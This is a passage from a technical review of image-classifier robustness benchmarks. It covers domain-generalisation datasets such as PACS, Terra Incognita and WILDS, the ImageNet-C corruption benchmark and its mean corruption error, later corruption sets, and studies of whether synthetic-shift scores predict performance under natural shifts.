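| VREx | 70.0 | −1 | 71.7 | +1 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 | −1 | 63.7 | +1 |

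(SagNet discourages a network from relying on style, and VREx penalises differences in loss between the training domains.)

No method has a positive score in both groups. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test on both kinds of shift, and suggest that testing on only one may explain why so few methods seem better than ERM.

The recommendation is sensible, but the table supports it only weakly. MMD has two points on the diversity datasets even though its average is lower than ERM's. It gained three points for beating ERM by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, and lost only one for trailing by 4.3 on Terra Incognita. On the correlation datasets, VREx and Group DRO each gained their only point on Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 29.9 and IRM 60.2. Without that artificial dataset, IRM's average lead over ERM of almost ten percentage points becomes a deficit of 0.3. No method beat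 ERM by much on CelebA and NICO, which contain real photos.

A further experiment used ImageNet-V2, a newer test set made to resemble ImageNet's original one. Its estimated correlation shift is 0.49 and its diversity shift 0.01. ERM scored 32.4, CORAL 31.9, SagNet 31.0 and RSC 28.3, so the two methods with the most points on diversity datasets scored lowest. This result is better evidence than the one from Colored MNIST because ImageNet-V2 wasn't designed to break a particular association, but it covers only four methods.

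### Whether drawings are a realistic test

Li and colleagues built PACS around depiction style because sketches and some styles of painting are scarcer than photos. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would prefer domains such as hospitals and cities, since someone who needs a cartoon classifier can label a few cartoons.

Both sides accept that domain generalisation is unnecessary where images from the new domain are easy to collect and label. They disagree about whether this is true of drawings, and the large sketch domain in PACS suggests that it often is. The argument that images are too scarce to collect is stronger for the work of a single painter or a small school, but PACS doesn't test this case because it puts all its paintings in one domain.

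Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic photos to recognise cartoons. This is less of a problem for PACS, where the training data for the cartoon test include paintings and sketches, but it is a fair question about DomainNet's Quick Draw domain, where accuracy is very low.

The same objection applies to their own suggestion, since a hospital could label some of its own tissue slides. The main difference is cost, because a pathologist's time is expensive and every new hospital would have to repeat the work. Staff may also not realise that they need new labels. A cartoon is obviously unlike a photo, but a slightly different stain may look unremarkable to a person and still cause a network to make errors. For this reason, Ye and colleagues recommend building datasets around such subtle shifts.

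PACS may still be useful for research even if classifying cartoons has few practical uses. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write in *WILDS* that shifts like those in PACS do not generally reflect what is likely to arise in practice, but they call such datasets important testbeds because a well-defined change is easier to study. They worry that the results may not hold for real-world shifts, and cite work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

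### Terra Incognita

Wildlife monitoring is a clear example of the need for domain generalisation. Biologists set up cameras triggered by heat or movement, often hundreds in one study. Experts then sort the photos by hand, which limits how much biologists can study. A classifier trained on photos from a few locations would save much of this work if it also worked at the others.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tests animal recognition on 57,868 images in 15 classes, from 20 camera locations chosen at random from a larger collection. The locations are all in the American Southwest, so that the species would stay the same and the main change would be the surroundings. The cameras also differ in type, angle and flash. Many photos are hard for people too, because the animal is far away, blurred, half out of the frame or hidden by a bush.

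A network trained on photos from ten of the locations had an error rate, excluding photos with no animal, of 19.1% on other photos from those ten and 41.0% on photos from nine new ones. The training photos came from even days and the test photos from odd days, because splitting the data at a single date would have added a change of season.

The higher error rate at new locations probably comes from differences in lighting, viewpoint and image quality as well as from changes in background. When Beery and colleagues cropped each photo to the animal, which removed most of the background, the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations (19.6%) as at the locations used in training (8.1%).

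The version in DomainBed is much smaller, with 4 locations, 10 classes and 24,788 images. ERM with a ResNet-50 averages 46.1% on it, compared with 59.0% at the new locations in the original study. Training on only three locations may explain part of the gap, though the networks and classes also differ. Four locations are also a small sample of possible camera sites.

Neither version tests a change of region. *WildIng* (2026) studies this by pairing Terra Incognita with Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from the African savanna. The species, vegetation and cameras all differ between the two, so a fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to any one of them.

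### WILDS

WILDS applies the same idea to ten datasets, six of which consist of images and one of molecular structures, with the rest made up of text and computer code. Koh and colleagues chose them with experts from each field, using three criteria:

1. The shift causes a large drop in performance.
2. The split between training and test data, and the way of scoring, reflect a real use.
3. The problem looks solvable, because the training data come from several domains and record which is which.

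Because of the first criterion, WILDS includes only shifts that harm performance, so it can't show how often realistic shifts do harm. For example, Koh and colleagues left out a dataset that tests object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations, because this realistic change made little difference to performance. The dataset is very close to one of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's two suggestions.

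Three of the datasets cover most of the changes that the standard benchmarks lack:

- iWildCam has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, and a model has to name the animal from a list of 182 species. The test photos come from new cameras.
- Camelyon17 has 455,954 small image patches from slides of lymph nodes, and a model has to decide whether each contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, which differ in their patients, their scanners and especially their stains.
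- FMoW has 523,846 satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and are scored on images from 2016 onwards.

The score for FMoW is a model's accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. All five regions appear in the training data, but some have far fewer images than others. Koh and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, in which the test concentrates on a group that was in the training data, perhaps in small numbers. In one example, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

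iWildCam is scored by macro F1. A model's F1 for a species is high when it finds most photos of that species and rarely labels other photos as that species. Macro F1 averages these scores across species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Score | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | CORAL, shifted | IRM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
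| Camelyon17 | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

If a model does well on old images and badly on new ones, the new images might simply be harder. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues compared models trained with and without recent images and tested both on recent images, so the gap of 16.3 points is a fair estimate of the shift's effect. The iWildCam scores come from different cameras, but Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training and testing at random, so neither group should be much harder. For Camelyon17, the in-distribution score of 93.2 comes from the training hospitals, so harder slides at the test hospital could explain part of the drop.

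The specialised methods did not close these gaps. CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points on iWildCam, but every other result in the table is below ERM's. Scores on Camelyon17 varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, that the order of the methods means little. The one clear improvement in WILDS was on a subpopulation shift in text, where Group DRO raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

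### Results since WILDS

Pretraining has made a much larger difference than these methods, at least on Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues trained their network from scratch, while Ye and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and scored 94.7% on the shifted test set with plain ERM. Other parts of the set-up differed too, but the result shows that the test slides are not especially hard. All 16 methods in that comparison scored between 91.2% and 95.5%, so a new method has little room for improvement when the network is pretrained.

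Networks trained from scratch still show the original gap. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals for the same kind of network as in WILDS, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals. Those two differ by 11 points, so the result at one new hospital may not be typical.

Progress on iWildCam and FMoW has been slower. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a CLIP vision transformer. Its own method penalises the network for using features that were inactive before fine-tuning.

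| Method | iWildCam, in-distribution (macro F1) | iWildCam, shifted (macro F1) | FMoW, shifted (worst-region accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 8.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| New method | 49.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

The new method has the highest shifted score on iWildCam and shares the highest on FMoW with a simpler penalty on changes to the features. Since these results all use one medium-sized backbone, larger models may do better. Compared with Koh and colleagues' ERM, the shifted scores are up by 7.1 points on iWildCam and 10.5 on FMoW, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of that. On iWildCam, the gap between familiar and new cameras is still 11.5 points, down from 16.0. (The in-distribution score for FMoW, 69.2%, is an average over regions, so it isn't comparable with the worst-region score.)

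### The objection that each dataset is too narrow

A good score on Camelyon17 is evidence that a method works on lymph-node slides, and perhaps on slides in general. Stains seem to be the main difference between the hospitals, so a researcher could score well by randomly changing the colours of the training images to imitate other stains. That would be useful to pathologists but of no obvious help with camera traps. PACS, by contrast, contains ordinary objects, but few users need to overcome its shift.

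In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) give evidence that methods rank differently in different applications. They trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on three tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. MBCD was the best of the nine at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.9% accuracy against 59.8% for ERM, but the worst at diagnosing motor faults, with 69.1% against 69.9%. GMP came sixth on the kitchen task and second on the motor task. On the third task, judging sentiment, the best method was only one point ahead of ERM.

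These tasks are quite different from image classification, but the same thing could easily happen with photos, slides and satellite images. Koh and colleagues address the problem by including many applications. A method that improved on ERM in most of them could reasonably be called useful in general, but none of the three methods they tried did. For a particular use, the dataset closest to it is probably a better guide than an average over ten datasets, provided that its domains differ in the same way as the places where the classifier will work.

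## How ImageNet-C and other corruption benchmarks work

Photos in all four standard benchmarks can be blurred, dim or badly compressed, but no domain isolates these faults. Corruption benchmarks isolate them by using software to damage labelled photos. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It is still widely used, and Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, call it "the standard distribution-shift benchmark".

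### The fifteen corruptions

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 programs that each damage a photo in a different way.

| Category | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur | Wrong focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, strong daylight |
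| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a small image, lossy file formats |

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, so each photo has 75 corrupted copies. The benchmark has 3.75 million test images in 1,000 classes, more than six times as many images as DomainNet. But they all derive from the same 50,000 photos and cover only 15 types of corruption, some of them closely related.

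Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, since that would overstate how well a classifier handles corruptions it hasn't seen in training. Researchers may train on any other images, including ones with other distortions. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

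Let C be a set of corruptions, and let c(x) be the image x after corruption c. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions in C:

E[ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ], averaged over c in C,

where f is the classifier and y is the correct label of x.

Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case instead. An attacker may add any change δ to an image, provided that its size stays below a limit b, and chooses the change that does most harm to this particular classifier. The score is the share of images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does:

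P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ < b ).

Adversarial changes target a classifier's weaknesses and can be too small for a person to see, while a corruption such as heavy fog is obvious but untargeted. A classifier that resists one may not resist the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested an adversarial defence that attackers had already defeated, and found that it still made a network's predictions flip 41% less often on small images that changed gradually through noise, blur, rotation and similar effects.

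Corruption robustness is defined as a classifier's average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by how often each one occurs in the real world. ImageNet-C instead gives all 15 corruption types and all five severities equal weight. Someone who classifies photos from a messaging app will see JPEG compression constantly and frosted-glass blur almost never, so the equal-weight average may be a poor guide for them. Scores for individual corruptions would be more useful.

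### Corruption error

Some corruptions do much more damage than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let Eₛ,c(f) be the share of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σₛ Eₛ,c(f) / Σₛ Eₛ,c(AlexNet), summed over s = 1, …, 5,

usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, a perfect classifier would score 0, and lower is better.

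A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is good at recognising objects in clean photos. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the damage adds:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σₛ [Eₛ,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σₛ [Eₛ,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)],

where E_clean is the error on the undamaged photos. The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but 56.5% under brightness changes, so an extra percentage point of error under brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. A different reference network would give different weights. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about images, but uses a different reference model for each of its two question sets, so its mCE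 scores can't be compared with those on ImageNet-C.

### What ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means

ResNet-50, trained only on clean ImageNet photos, has an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption error for Gaussian noise is 80, which means its error rate on noisy images is 80% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 gets about 0.80 × 88.6 = 71% of the noisy images wrong. The noise raises ResNet-50's error rate by about 47 points from 23.9% on clean photos, and AlexNet's by about 45 points from 43.5%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore 47/45, or about 104%.

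The table gives the same figures for some other corruptions. The ResNet-50 errors are approximate because they are calculated from the published AlexNet errors and corruption errors.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 23.9 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 89 | 126 |
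| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |
| Average of all 15 | 78.9 | 61 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Its error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean photos and about 18 points lower on corrupted ones, so corruption raises its error slightly more (37 points against 35). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE had improved mostly because overall accuracy had, and that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

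That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean photos correctly, so it has less accuracy to lose, and under noise it gets nearly everything wrong. ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy under corruption (39% out of 76%), while AlexNet keeps about 37% (21% out of 56.5%), so by that measure robustness did improve. The relative mCE also gives a lot of weight to corruptions that had relatively little effect on AlexNet. JPEG compression lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 17 points, so ResNet-50's 23-point drop produces a relative error of 132.

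Some other networks of the time improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50's error rate on clean photos (22.9%) is only slightly lower than ResNet-50's, but it has an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. A larger version, ResNeXt-101, scored 62.2 and 80.1.

### Current scores

Scores have fallen a lot since then. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several large backbones by linear probing, with each final layer trained on ordinary ImageNet photos. Lower is better in the last column.

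| Backbone | Accuracy on clean photos (%) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |

DINOv3, a seven-billion-parameter network trained on images without labels or captions, has the lowest score. It is unclear whether the table lists mCEs or plain average errors, but the improvement is large either way, since ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of about 61.

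In the 2019 results, networks with similar accuracy on clean photos mostly had similar corruption errors, but this is no longer reliably true. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photos, yet its ImageNet-C score is more than 10 points worse. This table shows that ImageNet-C still distinguishes between strong backbones, although *LAION-C* (2025) argues that older ImageNet-based tests have become less challenging for models trained on web-scale data.

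How the final layer is trained also affects scores. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of only 25.7% for CLIP on ImageNet-C, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under brightness changes. Two methods that adjust CLIP during testing raised the average to 25.8% and 26.3%. Published scores also differ in backbone, image resolution and the severities included, so a single score is hard to interpret without these details.

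### What control over the images buys

The PACS test and ImageNet-C both measure accuracy under covariate shift, but they work quite differently.

| | PACS, leaving one domain out | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Three labelled domains | Usually ordinary ImageNet photos, with no domain labels |
| Test images | Different pictures in each domain | The same 50,000 photos, damaged in 75 ways |
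| Size of the shift | Unknown | Five set levels |
| Labels | Come with each domain's own pictures | Carried over from the original photo |

ImageNet-C uses the same photos throughout, so each corrupted photo can be compared with its original. This makes it easy to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the images, which is hard to do with DomainNet's infographics. Class frequencies are identical in both versions, so there is also no label shift. With 50,000 photos, the standard error in accuracy from the choice of images is at most about 0.2 percentage points for any one corruption and severity.

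The severity levels let researchers check whether a method helps specifically with damaged images or with recognition in general. Cha and colleagues studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and can run faster by discarding some of them. They found that discarding more of the patches in the later layers improved accuracy for the same amount of computation. The gain was 0.28 points on clean photos and rose steadily with severity, to 1.17 points at level 5. An equal gain at every level would have suggested a generally better network.

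The assumption that damage leaves the label unchanged is weakest at the highest severity, level 5. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out this level because the damage often hides the object. If a person could not tell what the photo shows, the original label is still correct in a sense, but no classifier could be expected to find it. Part of the error at level 5 is therefore probably unavoidable.

This control limits the range of variation in ImageNet-C. Each image keeps the composition of an ordinary ImageNet photo, so a chair photographed from the front is still the same chair, seen from the front in the same room, after the software adds snow. ImageNet-C has no new viewpoints, contexts or object designs, and no paintings or sketches. It also applies one main corruption at a time, while a photo taken at night from a moving car may be dark, noisy and blurred at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich did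 save all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds a slight second corruption.

### Tuning to the fifteen corruptions

Because the 15 corruptions are public, researchers can design training methods that suit them, even without training on the corruptions themselves. Many methods that do well on ImageNet-C rely on augmentation, which can produce training images that resemble the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give an example in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several shifted copies of a photo produces an image that looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such images did better on motion blur without having trained on it.

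To test how general this was, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine common augmentations. For each corruption, they used a network's features to measure the distance to the most similar augmented image. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, smaller distances were associated with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The nearest augmentation mattered more than the average one. In a test with impulse noise, the error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

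Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"). They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 whose effects on a network's features differed most from those of the 15 in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would make about the same number of errors on both benchmarks. They chose the selection method before looking at results for any special augmentation. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50.

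| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

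AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each photo, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Patch Gaussian's larger loss makes sense because three of the 15 original corruptions are noise and, by Mintun and colleagues' measure, frosted glass blur behaves more like noise than like blur.

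The new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more training data or a different architecture. Three of them made fewer errors on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, and the largest increase was 1.1 points.

ImageNet-C̄ has its own weaknesses. Without two of its ten corruptions, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no advantage over ordinary training. That noise is also conceptually similar to impulse noise, a similarity the selection was meant to avoid. Checkerboard and concentric-wave corruptions rarely occur in real photographs, so ImageNet-C̄ is better for testing whether a gain generalises than whether it is useful.

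Mintun and colleagues liken the 15 corruptions to a very small test set and suggest holding out some dissimilar corruptions for a final test. The four spare corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the rest. ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57 to 89, which supports their point about size. If the 15 types were a random sample of possible corruptions, the mCE would have a standard error of about 2 points. Many researchers now use several sets. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests a new method on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC.

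### Corruptions that take account of depth

ImageNet-3DCC responds to a different complaint, that ImageNet-C's edits look unrealistic because they treat a photo as a flat surface. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects blur more than distant ones, but ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) designed 20 corruptions for *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, most of which use the distance from the camera to each part of the scene.

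Their fog shows the idea. If R(x) is the colour of the clean photo at pixel x, d(x) is the distance to whatever appears there, and A is the colour of the light in the air, then the foggy photo is

I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)),

where β sets the thickness of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, for instance, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its own colour and one 100 metres away keeps 14%.

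ImageNet photos don't include distances to objects, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with another network. On 1,280 images from a dataset with known distances, a test network made similar errors whether the corruptions used true or estimated distances, with a correlation of 0.79. To check realism, they compared their focus effects with those from Adobe After Effects on 200 images. A network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, and the correlation was clearly lower for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. This is reasonable evidence that the new blur is more realistic than the old one. However, the network's task was to estimate the orientation of surfaces, and the After Effects images were also simulations.

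Methods that do well on ImageNet-C mostly do well on ImageNet-3DCC too, but some of the gaps between them are smaller. ANT, which trains on noise designed to be difficult, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matches it on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much less on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C.

The full set of 20 corruptions includes changes of viewpoint and objects that partly hide one another, two of the things that ImageNet-C lacks. Both need a complete 3D model of the scene, which ImageNet photos do not have, so ImageNet-3DCC leaves them out and has only 12 corruptions. Neither set contains new objects or places, and researchers disagree about whether robustness to any simulated corruption carries over to photos with natural differences.

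### How corruptions compare with changes of domain

It would be useful to know whether the step from photos to sketches is larger or smaller than the step from clean photos to foggy ones. Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) offer a rough comparison in *RADAR*, a paper about predicting which extra training domains will help a classifier. They passed images from each domain through CLIP and averaged the features at the very start of the network, before its main layers. The distance between two domains is then the distance between their averages,

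‖μ_A − μ_B‖,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average features of domains A and B. They did the same for ImageNet-C, treating clean photos and each of five corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog, motion blur and snow) as separate domains.

In CLIP, the distances between domains in DomainNet and OfficeHome resembled those in ImageNet-C at severity 1, while the distances in PACS resembled those at severity 3. Quick Draw was an exception, as its distances from paintings and photos were more like those at severities 3 and 5. The pattern was similar but less clear in DINOv3, where distances in DomainNet and OfficeHome resembled those at severities 1 and 3, and distances in PACS resembled those at 3 and 5.

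So the benchmark with the most images and domains does not have the largest gaps between domains by this measure. PACS also has more diversity shift than DomainNet and OfficeHome in OoD-Bench's estimates. But Cadet and colleagues judged the resemblance by comparing colour-coded tables of distances, without a statistical test, and used it to explain why their own method had worked poorly on PACS. They also used only 20 ImageNet classes, 20 of OfficeHome's 65 and 10 of DomainNet's 345, and they left out the noise corruptions.

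Features this early in a network probably reflect colour, contrast and fine texture more than object shape. A photo and a drawing of a teapot could have similar features at this stage and still be hard to match later on. Two domains can even have the same average features without sharing any images. The distances also predict lost accuracy poorly. Comparisons with within-domain training suggest that the shifts in DomainNet, even without Quick Draw, reduce accuracy at least as much as those in PACS, although the distances between DomainNet's domains are smaller. A classifier that performs well at severity 1 of ImageNet-C may therefore still fail on DomainNet's clipart.

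## Whether benchmark scores predict performance under natural shifts

A benchmark that doesn't resemble real-world variation can still be useful if the classifiers that do best on it also do best in real use. For example, a network that classifies images accurately despite ImageNet-C's simulated frosted glass might also do so with photos from a new camera or country, even though few people take photos through frosted glass. Several groups have checked this by testing many networks on both synthetic and natural shifts. In these studies, a synthetic shift is one that software creates by editing images, and a natural shift is one between sets of unedited images that people collected in different ways.

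### Effective robustness

As with ImageNet-C's corruption error, a good score on shifted images may only reflect a network's general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5.

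To take account of this, they plot the two accuracies of many ordinary networks against each other and fit a line. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with accuracy x on the original test set. The effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose the line predicts 69% for a network that scores 80% on the original test and 83% for one that scores 90%. The network that scored 75% then has an effective robustness of +6 points, and the one that scored 76% has −7. (The line is only straight after each accuracy p is rescaled to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.)

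A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers both accuracies but lowers acc₁ more. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the network with the method and f the same network without it. A useful method should have positive values of both.

If a method beats ERM by a percentage point on PACS, the gain is in relative robustness and could come entirely from the network being better at recognising objects in general. The same is true of the large gains from replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50.

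### Robustness to corruptions and to new photos

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks included 78 with standard training, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The conditions included 38 types of corruption, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts.

Two of the natural shifts were ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. All the standard networks scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, but their scores on the two test sets fell almost exactly on a line (r² = 1.00). The linear fit between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was almost as good (r² = 0.95).

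Taori and colleagues then tested whether networks with high effective robustness to corruptions also had high effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Among the networks with non-standard training, the correlation was only 0.24, so robustness to corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. They report similar conclusions for the other natural shifts. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted effective robustness better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on them gave networks little effective robustness to new photos.

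The low correlation is partly statistical, because the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 among the accurate networks was about 2 points, which leaves little variation for any other score to predict. Another problem is bias in how the test set's photos were selected. Accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set, but one later estimate puts the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for this bias.

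Adversarial training did better on a different kind of natural shift. Taori and colleagues scored networks on the frame they handled worst in each short run of similar video frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such set. However, adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still the better choice.

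Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. One network trained on 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points on ImageNet-V2. Another, trained with the same collection, narrowed the gap between the two test sets only from 8.6 points to 7.5. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, or on 125 to 500 of its classes, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. More images or classes of the same kind therefore seem to move a network along the line but not above it, at least for datasets up to ImageNet's size.

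### Renditions, blurry photos and French shops

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) disputed the conclusion that synthetic tests are poor predictors of performance under natural shifts. It introduced four new datasets, each isolating certain changes.

ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. Most of the images came from Flickr. Paid annotators filtered them, and graduate students then checked the labels. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photos, so the renditions are a real change of style for a network trained only on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photos from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

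Real Blurry Images is a direct test of whether results on ImageNet-C's simulated blur hold for real blurry photos. It contains 1,000 photos from 100 classes, found by searching Flickr for a class name and the word "blurry". StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of businesses in 20 categories. Networks are trained on North American pictures from 2019 and tested on pictures taken with an older camera, in earlier years, or in France.

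The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The blur column averages four of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

| Network | ImageNet-C blurs (%) | Real blurry photos (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | French storefronts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| with speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| with style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
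| with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – |
| with pretraining on ten times more data | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – |
| with adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 | – |

(Style transfer repaints training photos in the style of artworks. DeepAugment distorts them by passing them through a network with randomly altered weights.)

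The networks' ranking on simulated blur predicts their ranking on real blur well, with a rank correlation of 0.95 over the nine rows. It predicts their ranking on the renditions in ImageNet-R fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80. It hardly predicts their ranking on the French storefronts, which test a change of country, where the correlation is 0.10, though only five networks have a score there.

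The ranking of networks carries over from simulated to real blur better than the size of their gains does. DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. Four of the networks are within 0.6 points of each other on the real photos, too close to rank with only 1,000 images. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", but this claim is broader than their evidence because they had no set of real photos with noise, fog, snow or heavy compression.

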